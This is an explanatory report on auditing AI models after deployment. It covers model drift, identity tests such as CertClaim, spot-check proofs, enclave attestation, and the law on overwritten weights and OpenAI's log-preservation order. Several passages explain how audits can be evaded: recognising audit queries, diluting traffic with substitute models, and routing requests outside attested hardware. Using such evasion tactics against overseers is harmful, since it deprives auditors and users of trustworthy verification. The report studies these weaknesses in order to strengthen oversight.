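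| Effect on the amount GPT-4.1 invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite rather than other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female rather than male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French rather than white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British rather than US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

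Founders from elite universities received €16,950 more on average in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. Taken together, the nine effects changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). But Facchini used only 36 founder names, and no individual change was statistically significant in the stricter test that accounts for this. The 2025 run also did not record which model the server reported using, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 answered is that the code requested it.

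### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit goes out of date. In version drift, the model stays the same but the company changes how it serves it, for example by altering the hardware, the default settings or a safety filter. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back its model Fable 5 with the same weights but a new filter. In product drift, the company withdraws the model or puts a different one behind its name. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a change it announced in a changelog.

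The change in GPT-4.1 could be version drift, since OpenAI says in its documentation that it adjusts its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output. But Facchini can't rule out that OpenAI replaced the model, because the answers alone don't show which happened.

When a company replaces a model, an old audit can mislead the next auditor about where to look. All the models favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 runs of the main comparison, but in different ways. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded €30,435 more. Its 2026 successor gave them only €9,403 more but funded them 33 percentage points more often, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

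Companies give customers little time to repeat an audit before withdrawing a model. Stated notice periods for standard models range from none at Google, through two to three weeks at Together AI and 60 days at Anthropic, to six months at OpenAI and Mistral. Facchini could compare stated and actual notice in two cases, and in both the company gave three months instead of six. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason when it announced the end of GPT-4.1. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model, yet New York City's rules on hiring tools let an employer rely on one audit for up to a year.

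Facchini proposes that organisations repeat an audit whenever the model changes, and that every response name the model version that produced it. This would have revealed Google's substitution, but it can miss version drift. Between September and October 2026, the preference for elite founders in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, while the version name in its responses stayed the same. Facchini retested each model only once, so this may be ordinary variation between runs. A dishonest company could also keep sending the old label. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes a way to verify a model's answers, makes the same objection to signed receipts, because the party being checked writes them.

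### Statistical tests of identity

An outsider can test a service without the company's help by comparing its answers with those of the model it claims to run. Researchers have mostly used such tests on resellers, which offer many developers' models through one service and can save money by supplying a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers and found that one was selling, as GPT-5, what looked like GLM-4-9B, a small model from another developer. *KBF* (2026) compares the factual errors that models make repeatedly, because different models seldom make the same ones. It flagged 7 of 28 services on six platforms.

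A company can also use the cheaper model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution, and notes that most existing tests return only a yes or no and can't estimate what share of requests the company has diverted. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to give, because dilution leaves a few answers that stand out, whereas a legitimate change of settings tends to shift all the answers a little.

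Legitimate changes to a service are a serious problem for these tests, as *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper studies coding agents, which are AI services that write and run software for a customer. The company behind such a service may switch the model's step-by-step reasoning on or off, or add a system prompt, without changing the model. The team ran an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine legitimate configurations and applied six published tests. Every test wrongly flagged the service in at least one configuration, and three did so whenever reasoning was off.

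When the team compared honest services with the default configuration only, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the rate of false accusations from 23.7% to 37.0%. The same model behaves differently in different configurations, and a larger sample detects that difference more reliably, so the test more often wrongly flags an honest service as running a different model.

CertClaim avoids this by making the permitted configurations part of the claim:

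1. The auditor lists the configurations that the company may use.
2. It runs the genuine model on coding tasks in each of them, and records how the model works and how it answers certain test questions.
3. It gives the suspect service similar tasks and calculates a value p for each configuration. A low p means that the genuine model would rarely behave this way in that configuration.
4. It accuses the company only if the highest of these values is at most 0.05.

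An honest company is using one of the listed configurations, and the p-value for that configuration falls to 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time. However many tasks the auditor sets, it therefore accuses an honest company at most 5% of the time. CertClaim also combines all the evidence within each configuration before comparing configurations. Otherwise, a substitute could pass by resembling the genuine model with reasoning on in one respect and the genuine model with reasoning off in another.

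The team tested this on eight claimed models in 18 settings. The rate of false accusations was consistent with the 5% limit in all of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, CertClaim caught 97% of the substitutes on average. The hardest to catch were blends of the claimed model's weights with those of a close relative. Services that diverted less of their traffic were also harder to catch. One round of tasks caught 88 to 100% of those that diverted half their traffic and 71 to 100% of those that diverted about a quarter.

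A company can evade detection even more effectively if it recognises the audit. CertClaim relies partly on special test questions, which look different from normal coding work. When the simulated company answered half of these questions with the genuine Qwen model, the chance of detecting a compressed version of that model fell to 15%. The coding tasks can also reveal the audit. A simple text classifier trained on ten leaked audits recognised over 99% of audits that used invented tasks, but only about 1% of audits that used real problems from the same software projects as other customers' requests.

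The auditor also needs reference answers from the genuine model. It can run an open model itself to get them, but for closed models Lu and colleagues take them from the developer's official service. This can expose a reseller that substitutes another model, but if the developer changes its official service, the reference answers change too. To test the developer, an auditor would have to save reference answers at the time of the audit, for every configuration the developer may later use.

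Even a correct result has limited value for an audit. CertClaim accepts a new system prompt if it is on the list, which suits a customer who wants to know whether they are getting the model they pay for. But a new system prompt can make a product unfair or dangerous, so the old audit may no longer apply.

#### Why answers can't show which part changed

If the auditor does find a change in behaviour, the answers don't reveal its cause. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves this for software that adjusts the probability of each word after the model has calculated it. Let P(w) be the model's own probability for a word w, and Q(w) the probability that the company wants. The software multiplies each P(w) by

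Q(w) / P(w)

and users get exactly the distribution Q, provided that the model gave every word in it some chance to begin with.

Suppose a model recommends brand A 40% of the time and brand B 60%. Software that multiplies A's probability by 1.5 and B's by two-thirds reverses the two figures. A retrained model could produce the same reversed figures, and no number of questions would distinguish it from the original model running with that software. Camargo offers no evidence that major companies secretly steer answers this way.

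### Random checks against a commitment

A stronger method requires the company to commit to a model and then prove, for a few requests chosen at random, that this model produced the answers. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, designed such a system for models whose weights are secret:

1. The company publishes a hash of the model it claims to run.
2. For each request, its server records the scores that led to each token of the answer, and sends the user a commitment to this record.
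3. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. Once it has an answer, it reveals that it is the auditor and demands a proof.
4. The company recomputes the answer with the committed model at high numerical precision, and proves how far the recorded scores lie from the recomputed ones.

As in proof-of-learning, results never match exactly even when the developer is honest, because rounding on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, can vary from run to run. A tiny difference can change one token, and the rest of the answer then diverges. The recomputation therefore reuses the original answer's tokens and compares only the scores at each step.

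Large differences are much more common when the company cheats. The team turned the scores into probabilities and measured the distance between the two sets on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With Meta's Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps when the company was honest. This rose to 1.7% when the company saved money by running the model at lower precision than promised, and to 11% when it used the much smaller Llama 3 8B instead.

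The test flags a request if too many steps show a large difference. It caught 42 to 99% of requests that a smaller model had answered, but only 1.3 to 10.3% of those answered at lower precision. It flagged none of the few thousand honest requests in the experiment, so the team extrapolated to estimate that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 100,000.

Even a low detection rate is enough if the company cheats often. By the same reasoning as for canary queries, the number of checks the auditor needs is

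N = ln η / ln(1 − αd)

where α is the share of requests on which the company cheats, d is the chance that the test flags such a request, and η is the risk of missing the cheating that the auditor accepts. If the company cheats on 10% of requests and the test flags 1% of those, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of at least one flag. At a detection rate of 42%, 70 checks are enough. But if the company cheats on only one request in 1,000, and the test flags 1% of those, the auditor needs about 300,000. A company that gives a different model to a small group of users could therefore escape for a long time.

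The team would allow up to three flagged requests in a day of 3,000 checks, so that an honest company almost never fails. A company that cheats on 10% of requests has at least a 30% chance of failing on any day. If the daily results are independent, its chance of passing every day for a month is about 1 in 40,000.

The record takes up about 1 KB per token, and keeping it slowed the servers by 1% or less. Producing a proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as running the request normally, but a large service would have to prove only a tiny fraction of its answers. The company may delete the records if nobody asks for a proof within a set period, so the auditor can't use them to investigate an old complaint.

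Guo and colleagues present the system as an alternative to trusted hardware, but their prototype computes its proofs inside a protected area of an Intel processor, so the auditor still has to trust Intel. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove that dependence, but according to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient system takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a fast server takes to process the prompt. That system also proves the result for a simplified model that calculates with whole numbers. The company's real model sometimes gives a different answer, and then even an honest company can't produce a proof.

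The analysis covers only companies that cheat to save money. It excludes a developer that would use extra computation to deceive the auditor, perhaps to keep a profitable but dangerous model in service. The proof links an answer only to the user's message and the committed model, so a chatbot with a hidden system prompt, filters or a search tool would need commitments to those as well.

### Trusted execution environments

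A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. It encrypts the data in its memory, so even the machine's owner can't read or alter the work inside. In a process called attestation, the chip can also sign a statement of exactly which software it loaded, using a secret key that never leaves the hardware.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks that the recipient of such a statement must make. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the hash of the software must match that of an approved version, and the statement must contain a random number that the recipient has just supplied. The last check stops the company from reusing an old statement.

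#### Attestable Audits step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to link the audit to the answers that users later receive. Their protocol has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer sends it there in encrypted form, and the enclave makes a compressed version. The enclave signs a statement that contains the hashes of both versions.
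2. **Audit.** The developer loads the encrypted model into a fresh enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test questions and test code. Neither can see what the other has loaded. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the code.
3. **Use.** The developer loads the model into another enclave, which compares its hash with the one in the audit statement and stops if they differ. Each user then receives an answer with a signed statement that links the model, the audit result, the question and the answer.

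The enclave publishes the statements from the first two stages in a transparency log, a public record that anyone can consult and nobody can quietly delete entries from. If the developer later swaps the model, the hash no longer matches. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder to train a model on the test data in advance.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of the GPU, but their prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens give a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure appears to describe the same kind of processor without an enclave.

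Compression also makes the audit weaker evidence about the product. The team suggests that a developer could audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, using the statement from the first stage to connect the two. That statement proves that one model came from the other, but not that they behave alike. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full one 58.9%, though part of the difference came from other settings.

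#### Enclaves on GPUs

Newer hardware removes most of these problems. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the protected mode of NVIDIA's GPUs adds less than 7% to the running time of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. Guo and colleagues cite a higher figure of about 20%, so the slowdown depends on the set-up, but both figures are small compared with the prototype's. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues could not spread a model across several protected GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation also encrypts the connections between GPUs, so larger models can run across several of them.

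Researchers have also built the check on the weights into working GPU systems. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the software that the chip attests contains the hashes of the approved model files and loads only those files. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reduces the work by hashing the weights once at startup and covering a batch of answers with one hardware signature. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) uses an enclave on the main processor to check an ordinary GPU's calculations, so the GPU needs no protected mode.

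A few companies already publish attestations. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes requests from Apple devices, combines attestation with published copies of its software, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service with a public policy that names the approved versions of the model, the system prompt and the software that runs the model.

Most customers of the leading developers can't make this kind of check. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the services through which Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models, and found that none offered attested answers. It considers the technology mature enough for companies to offer them within two to three years if a regulator required it. Without such a rule, each company decides whether to offer them, because customers can't switch on an enclave in the company's data centre.

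#### Trust in the hardware

Attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chip's manufacturer, including its secret keys and built-in software. In a cloud service, the customer may also have to trust the cloud company. Amazon is both the manufacturer and the cloud company for the enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues used. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, for instance by deducing secrets from patterns in encrypted memory. The signed statement identifies the software version, so users can reject a version, but only after someone has discovered a flaw in it.

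Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that users can choose which one to trust. This makes a false result harder to produce, but it puts the developer's secrets at greater risk, because one broken enclave is enough to leak the model.

#### What the signed statement has to cover

An attestation proves nothing about software that the chip didn't measure. If it covers only the weights, the developer can still change the system prompt, add a filter or adjust the probabilities of words. Camargo proposes a signed, timestamped statement with separate hashes for the weights, the rules that modify the model's output, the settings for choosing words and the code that runs the service. *Trusted Model Environment* also includes the system prompt. Once an auditor has inspected the prompt and rules, they can stay secret while the hashes are public.

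Routing is harder to control, because a developer could run the audited model in an enclave and send most requests to another model elsewhere. A signed statement with every answer would expose this, but only if users or their software check the statements and reject answers without one. If the developer chooses which answers to show the auditor, it can show only those from the enclave.

A model that passed its audit may behave differently after its tools give it new material to read, even though every hash still matches. An enclave can prove which search program it ran and record the pages that came back, but it can't control what those pages will contain later.

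The hashes also change with every update, including one that only repairs a security flaw. If every change invalidated the audit, developers would have a reason to delay repairs, so a regulator would have to decide which changes require a new audit. A hash can't help with that decision because it doesn't show how the model's behaviour has changed. To find that out, the auditor has to test the new version and compare it with a stored copy of the old one.

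## When does retraining a model destroy evidence?

A developer that updates a model may overwrite the old version instead of storing it. If a user then sues over something the old version did, the court has to decide how to treat the missing evidence. Judges have faced this problem for three centuries, and their rules also cover AI developers, but no court appears to have applied them to the weights of a retrained model.

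### From a missing jewel to missing emails

The rules go back to *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a jeweller, who removed the stone from its setting and refused to return it. The boy sued, but without the stone nobody could tell what it was worth. The judge told the jury that unless the jeweller produced it and showed that it was not of the highest quality, they should "presume the strongest against him" and award the value of the best jewels. According to the report in Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments*, several members of the trade testified to the value of the best stone that would fit the setting. The presumption was harsh, but the size of the setting limited the award. The jeweller could also escape the presumption by producing the stone, whereas a developer that has overwritten its only copy of a model can't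 produce the model.

According to New Law Journal, English judges have recently relied on the case in several significant decisions, and it is relevant to phone hacking, professional negligence and any other dispute where useful evidence has gone missing.

When evidence has been destroyed, American courts first ask whether the party that destroyed it had a duty to preserve it. *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* (Scheindlin, 2003) is an influential ruling on when this duty begins. Laura Zubulake, an equities trader, had sued the bank UBS for sex discrimination and said the proof was in its employees' emails. Some backup tapes holding those emails were missing. In August 2001, when Zubulake complained to the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, UBS had told its staff to keep relevant documents. Judge Scheindlin held that the duty had begun in April, because almost everyone who dealt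 with Zubulake already thought she might sue. Some had labelled emails about her as confidential legal advice without sending them to a lawyer.

Once the duty begins, a company must suspend its routine deletion and keep one copy of every relevant document that exists or it later creates. It doesn't have to keep everything, a requirement Scheindlin thought would cripple large companies. One way to comply is to make a mirror image of the computer system on the day the duty begins. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be a snapshot of the model.

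A lawsuit is always possible, so courts require something more definite before imposing a duty to preserve evidence. Kuperman (2010) reviewed the decisions in *Case Law on Elements of a Potential Preservation Rule*, written for the committee that drafts the federal rules of civil procedure. A letter openly threatening a lawsuit is enough to trigger the duty, even without a request to preserve evidence. In one case, the letters only hinted at a claim and left room for a settlement, and the sender waited nearly two years before suing. The court held that those letters had not triggered the duty.

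In one case in Kuperman's review, a court held that a tax audit did not trigger the duty to preserve evidence, because the company had resolved such disputes with the tax authority before and the procedure existed to avoid lawsuits. A developer could argue that an AI audit gives it no reason to expect a lawsuit either, so it is free to keep replacing its models as usual.

### Why the federal rule now requires intent

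In *Residential Funding Corporation v. DeGeorge Financial Corp* (Cabranes, 2002), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that ordinary negligence can justify an adverse inference. Residential Funding had won $96.4 million at trial after failing to produce emails from the last three months of 1998, the critical period. It said it couldn't retrieve them from its backup tapes, but a contractor for the other side found 950,000 emails on the tapes within four days. Judge Cabranes wrote that each party should bear the risk of its own negligence. He quoted another judge's point that whether evidence was destroyed deliberately or carelessly makes little difference to the party that needs it.

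Other federal appeals courts disagreed, and in 2015 an amendment to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) settled the question for electronic information. In its official note, reproduced on the website e-Discovery Team, the drafting committee rejects *Residential Funding* by name. If someone destroys evidence to keep it out of court, they probably knew it was harmful, so a jury can reasonably infer that it was. A careless loss doesn't support that inference, because the missing information could have helped either side. The emails in *Residential Funding* fit this reasoning, because the contractor managed to print 4,000 of them, 30 were relevant, and none seemed to damage the company that had failed to produce them.

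The committee also believed that companies were spending too much to store data because they feared severe penalties. Its reasoning has had some influence outside the federal courts. Utah Courts' *URCP Jan 25 Agenda* (2017) describes a judge reading the note aloud to a state rules committee that tries to keep Utah's rules consistent with the federal ones.

Under the amended rule, a federal court asks the following questions:

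1. Should the party have kept the information because it was in a lawsuit or could expect one?
2. Did the information disappear because the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it?
3. Is it impossible to restore the information or replace it from another source?
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".
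5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information in the lawsuit? If so, the court may presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the whole case against that party.

The fourth question doesn't require any proof of bad intent, and the fifth doesn't require separate proof of harm.

Courts were slow to adopt the new rule. The article *Amended Rule 37(e)* counts more than 60 decisions that ignored it, often without explanation. The Second Circuit sometimes kept using the old standard until its decision in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) made clear that negligence is not enough for the severe penalties. A party's knowledge that it was losing the information is not enough either. The other side must show that the party more likely than not intended to deprive it of the information.

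*Hoffer* shows how difficult it can be to prove intent. Richard Hoffer said that police officers used excessive force when they arrested him, and that one of them fired a Taser at him twice. The officer testified that the video of the first use "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer's girlfriend testified that she had heard another officer, who was holding a USB drive, say, "It shows everything that we did and nothing that he did." The trial judge doubted that the first video had ever existed, found no evidence of intent and refused to give the jury an adverse inference instruction. The appeals court upheld the decision.

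### A complaint letter and an overwritten model

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together, and he ends up in hospital. On 3 March the developer receives a letter from the user's lawyer describing the injury and threatening to sue. On 24 March the developer fine-tunes the model to stop giving such advice and saves the new weights over the old ones. The user then sues in a federal court in New York.

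The duty to preserve almost certainly began when the letter arrived, or earlier if the developer's staff already expected a claim. If the letter had come in April, after the retraining, and the developer had no other reason to expect a lawsuit, Rule 37(e) would not apply. That would be true even if a regulation required the developer to keep old versions, because, according to the committee's note, breaking a separate record-keeping rule doesn't by itself prove a breach of the duty to preserve evidence for a particular lawsuit.

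#### Are weights electronic information?

Federal rules define electronically stored information to include data "stored in any medium from which information can be obtained". Subject to Inquiry, a blog of the law firm McGuireWoods, notes that the definition makes no exception for AI, and that a court has ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs. Model weights are also data stored in computer files, so they should qualify too, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

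The user's lawyer could argue that a model is tangible evidence, more like a product than a document, because an expert would run it to see what it does, much as an engineer would test a failed brake. The article *Rule 37(e)* (2015) explains that the 2015 amendment did not change the law on tangible evidence, and in *Hoffer* the Second Circuit left *Residential Funding* in force for evidence that isn't electronic. If the court accepted the lawyer's argument, negligence could therefore be enough for an adverse inference. The argument is probably weak, since the definition of electronically stored information depends on how a party stores information and not on how an expert would use it.

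#### Did the developer take reasonable steps?

The rule doesn't require perfection, and the committee's note says courts should consider a party's resources and its experience with lawsuits. Routine overwriting in good faith counts in the developer's favour, but a developer that expects a lawsuit may have to interrupt the routine. The committee's earlier note, from 2006, says a party may not let automatic deletion continue to get rid of information it must keep.

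A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes and would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. A company that could afford to fine-tune such a model could easily have copied it first, so if it didn't, a court would probably find that it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve evidence. It is less clear what else the developer should have kept, because the chatbot's answer may also have depended on a system prompt, a filter and a collection of documents that change every day. According to Subject to Inquiry, courts do not yet appear to have considered what steps are reasonable for AI.

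The answer could also differ if the user sued a pharmacy that had licensed the chatbot. The pharmacy would have to preserve what it controls, including data it has a contractual right to retrieve from the developer. That right might cover conversations with the pharmacy's customers, but it would seldom cover the model's weights.

#### Can anything replace the old weights?

If the only question is what the chatbot told the user, the answer is available from an output log, so the court should take no further measures. But if the user also wants to show that the model gave the same dangerous advice to many people, or that it ignored warnings in the conversation, his expert would need to run the model and vary the questions.

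A February checkpoint might be a good substitute for the March weights if the developer changed little in between, but without the March weights it would be hard to verify that the two models behaved alike. Repeating the original training would not reproduce the March weights exactly. The retrained weights may also help, because an expert might be able to restore the suppressed advice with a little more training. That would be evidence that the old model could give such advice, but it would not show how readily it did so.

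#### Did the loss harm the user's case?

The rule doesn't specify who has to prove harm. The committee thought it could be unfair to make someone prove it when they never saw the lost information, but courts still expect that person to give some idea of what it contained. In *SA&H Alabama Holdings, LLC v. Last Minute Investments B Inc* (D. Del. 2026), the judge looked for "plausible, concrete suggestions" about the missing evidence. The user could point to the log of his own conversation and to similar complaints from others.

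If the judge finds harm, she can let both sides tell the jury about the overwriting. She could also exclude the developer's own safety tests of the old model, because nobody else can now check them. She could not stop the developer from defending itself on the central issue, since the committee's note reserves measures that severe for intentional destruction.

#### Did the developer intend to destroy evidence?

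The user's request for an adverse inference would probably fail on intent. The developer retrained the model to stop it from hurting people, which is a good reason to change it. The developer may well have known that the old weights would be lost, but after *Hoffer* knowledge is not enough. The user would need evidence that the developer wanted to keep the old model out of court, such as a message saying so or a backup system that kept every version except this one.

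The evidence of bad faith was stronger in the Delaware case. Before the buyers of several heating and cooling businesses sued the former owner, he had deleted text messages to an ex-employee. The judge found that his duty to preserve evidence began in October 2023, when the buyers sent demand letters to the ex-employee and others, because his messages showed that he thought he might be next. He admitted the deletion only after his side had denied it for months. The judge ordered an adverse inference for those messages but refused one for gaps in his call records, because the buyers had not shown that he had suppressed anything there. She also found that the proof of bad faith was "clear and convincing", which is a stricter standard than the one in *Hoffer*, so a developer's chances may depend on where the user sues.

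A careful developer would not make such an admission and would have a sensible explanation for retraining, so the user would most likely get the lesser measures.

### Making the repair and keeping a copy

Suppose the developer makes the same repair on the same day, but first copies the old weights and system prompt to separate storage. The information isn't lost, so Rule 37(e) doesn't apply and nobody has to investigate the developer's motives. The public gets the safer model just as quickly.

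The repair itself is also unlikely to count against the developer. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a party can't use later repairs to prove negligence or a product defect. *§ 9.07 Adverse Inferences* explains that without this rule, a court might treat the repair as an admission of fault. A court may still admit the repair for another purpose, such as rebutting the developer's claim that no safer version was feasible. No court appears to have decided whether fine-tuning counts as a repair under the rule, but it probably does if it makes the same injury less likely.

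Repairing a physical product often destroys evidence. The owner of a building, for example, can't mend a broken stair and also keep it exactly as it was when someone fell. But a developer can copy a model before changing it, so even when a dangerous model should be retrained quickly, urgency is a poor excuse for overwriting the original.

Rule 407 doesn't exclude the old model from evidence, though. Its behaviour at the time of the injury is direct evidence of what went wrong, and the user's expert could run it thousands of times to measure how often it gives the same advice. A developer that expects bad results therefore has a reason not to keep a copy of the old model.

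### Who gains when evidence disappears

Suppose 100 developers each face a lawsuit over an old model. If the court could see how the models behaved, each developer would owe between nothing and $10 million, with the amounts spread evenly around an average of $5 million. If courts treat a missing model as average, any developer that would owe more than $5 million saves money by destroying its model. About 50 developers are in this position, and they save an average of $2.5 million each.

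A court that noticed this would stop treating missing models as average. If only the worse half disappear, the average missing model should cost its developer $7.5 million. Once courts award that much, only developers with even worse models gain from destroying them, and the average rises again. If developers destroy every model that would cost them more than t million dollars, the right award for a missing model is

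(t + 10) / 2

This is more than t until t reaches 10. The process ends when the court presumes the worst about any missing model, as the judge did in *Armory*. No developer then gains by destroying a model.

The calculation assumes that developers destroyed every missing model on purpose. If ten of the 100 developers instead lost theirs by accident, they should owe $5 million each on average. If the court presumes the worst, they will pay $10 million each, which is $50 million too much in total. Companies do lose evidence by accident. In a case before the Fifth Circuit, a company's lawyer left a box of documents at her secretary's desk overnight, and someone accidentally burned the contents, including an irreplaceable original file.

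Rule 37(e) reserves the harsh presumption for deliberate destruction, which protects the unlucky developers but makes everything depend on proof of intent. Suppose a court that recognises deliberate destruction awards $10 million, and one that doesn't awards the average of $5 million. If courts recognise it with probability p, a developer that destroys its model can expect to pay, in millions,

10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p

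If courts recognise one case of destruction in five, destroying a model costs a developer $6 million on average, and the 40 developers whose models would cost them more than that if kept still gain by destroying them. If courts recognise half, 25 developers still gain. Lesser measures, legal fees and reputational damage would reduce the number who gain, but some will gain as long as destruction is hard to prove and the penalty is no higher than the worst result an honest developer could face.

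Cabranes and the drafting committee were partly answering different questions. The committee was right that carelessly losing evidence doesn't by itself show what the evidence probably contained. Cabranes was deciding who should bear the risk of not knowing, and he put it on the party that could have prevented the loss. He also warned that if courts demand too much proof of what the evidence contained, people who destroy evidence will benefit.

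His position is stronger for model weights than for emails. A large company's employees write and delete emails all day, and some relevant ones will disappear whatever the company does. Retraining a model is deliberate, and the developer can easily copy the weights first, so accidental loss after a complaint should be rare. Intent is also harder to recognise, because nearly every retraining has a legitimate purpose. But a developer with hundreds of experimental versions could still lose a relevant one innocently, and a strict rule would give it a reason to store them all.

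### Late action and missing records

Spoliation law arguably acts too late. The duty to preserve evidence begins only when a lawsuit is foreseeable, and biased decisions may go unnoticed for years while the developer replaces the model many times. A court can punish the developer for the loss but can't recover the old model. Judges also decide case by case, so a developer can't know in advance exactly which versions to keep or for how long.

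The person harmed must also know that something is missing. Hoffer's request failed partly because the judge wasn't convinced that the first video had existed, and a developer may replace a model several times under the same product name without telling anyone. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which people who challenge an AI system often have to justify their request for access with information that only access would give them. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings where a party sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program for analysing DNA evidence. A developer could similarly argue that it had no reason to keep old weights that the other side had no right to see. Cen and colleagues list the duty to keep model versions among the issues that parties still contest.

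A developer can also avoid making records. The duty to preserve in *Zubulake* covers documents that exist when the duty begins and those the company creates later, but it doesn't require the company to create any. Rule 37(e) likewise applies only to information that a party has lost. A developer that never logs its chatbot's answers, or never writes down the results of its safety tests, may therefore have nothing to preserve. It does have to store a model's weights to serve the model, but it can replace them so often that the version that caused an injury is usually gone before anyone complains.

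Criminal law can apply even if nobody has threatened to sue. Section 1519 of title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to knowingly destroy or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation. The investigation need not have begun, as long as the person acted in contemplation of it. A developer that overwrote a model to keep it from a federal regulator could therefore commit a crime, though prosecutors would have to prove its intent beyond reasonable doubt.

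## What happened when a court ordered OpenAI to keep evidence?

A judge who fears that evidence will disappear can order a company to keep it. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang did this in May 2025 in *In re OpenAI*, a group of copyright lawsuits in New York, and the two sides are still arguing about whether OpenAI obeyed. Her order covered output logs and didn't mention model weights, but an order to keep weights would raise the same problems.

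The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023. It accused them of copying millions of its articles to train models, and said ChatGPT reproduced some of the text for users. Other news publishers brought similar suits, and a group of book authors also sued. Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Wang handles disputes about evidence.

The publishers had gotten ChatGPT to reproduce articles, but OpenAI replied that they had used contrived prompts, including one with a threat of "thermonuclear war". A lawyer for The Times agreed that its examples were not meant to show how an average user behaves. Measuring how often ordinary users received newspaper text was possible only with the output logs.

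### From a letter to an order

On 23 January 2024, The Times asked OpenAI in a letter to preserve users' requests and the models' output, including output that repeated training material. The letter is central to the request for sanctions that the publishers suing OpenAI filed in July 2026 (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

OpenAI answered in February 2024 that it would keep following its privacy policy, and that storing every chat indefinitely would be "inappropriate, overly burdensome, not proportional, and not feasible". In a May brief, OpenAI (2025) said The Times never replied and did not object until December 2024. The publishers contradict this account by citing an email from The Times dated 5 March 2024. OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence had begun by the time The Times sued, with or without a letter. But the exchange is relevant to OpenAI's intent, because the company argues that it told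 The Times openly what it was doing.

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. Wang refused, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. According to *Order* (Wang, 2025), OpenAI still had not said in its later answers whether it had taken such steps or would do so without a court order. The publishers had also submitted figures suggesting that users were deleting a significant number of chats. On 13 May Wang ordered the company to set aside and keep any output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

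### The privacy objection

OpenAI asked the judge to withdraw the order. It said that people use ChatGPT to plan household budgets, write wedding vows and discuss their most private thoughts, and rely on being able to delete those chats. It compared the order to stopping all Gmail users from deleting emails in case a few contained a copied article. It also said that keeping everything across all its products would take months of engineering work and make it harder to comply with privacy laws.

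OpenAI also noted that, by the publishers' own estimate, at most 0.006% of the data was relevant. OpenAI said it had over 60 billion stored records, and 0.006% of 60 billion is still 3.6 million.

OpenAI's more persuasive point was that the publishers already had billions of stored chats to examine and no evidence that the deleted ones were different. To test this, OpenAI offered two random samples: one of chats it normally kept, and one that mixed those with chats it would normally have deleted. Mixing them would have made any difference harder to see. Suppose deleted chats make up a tenth of the total and are twice as likely as the others to contain newspaper text. The mixed sample would then have only 10% more chats containing newspaper text than the first sample, while a sample of deleted chats alone would have twice as many.

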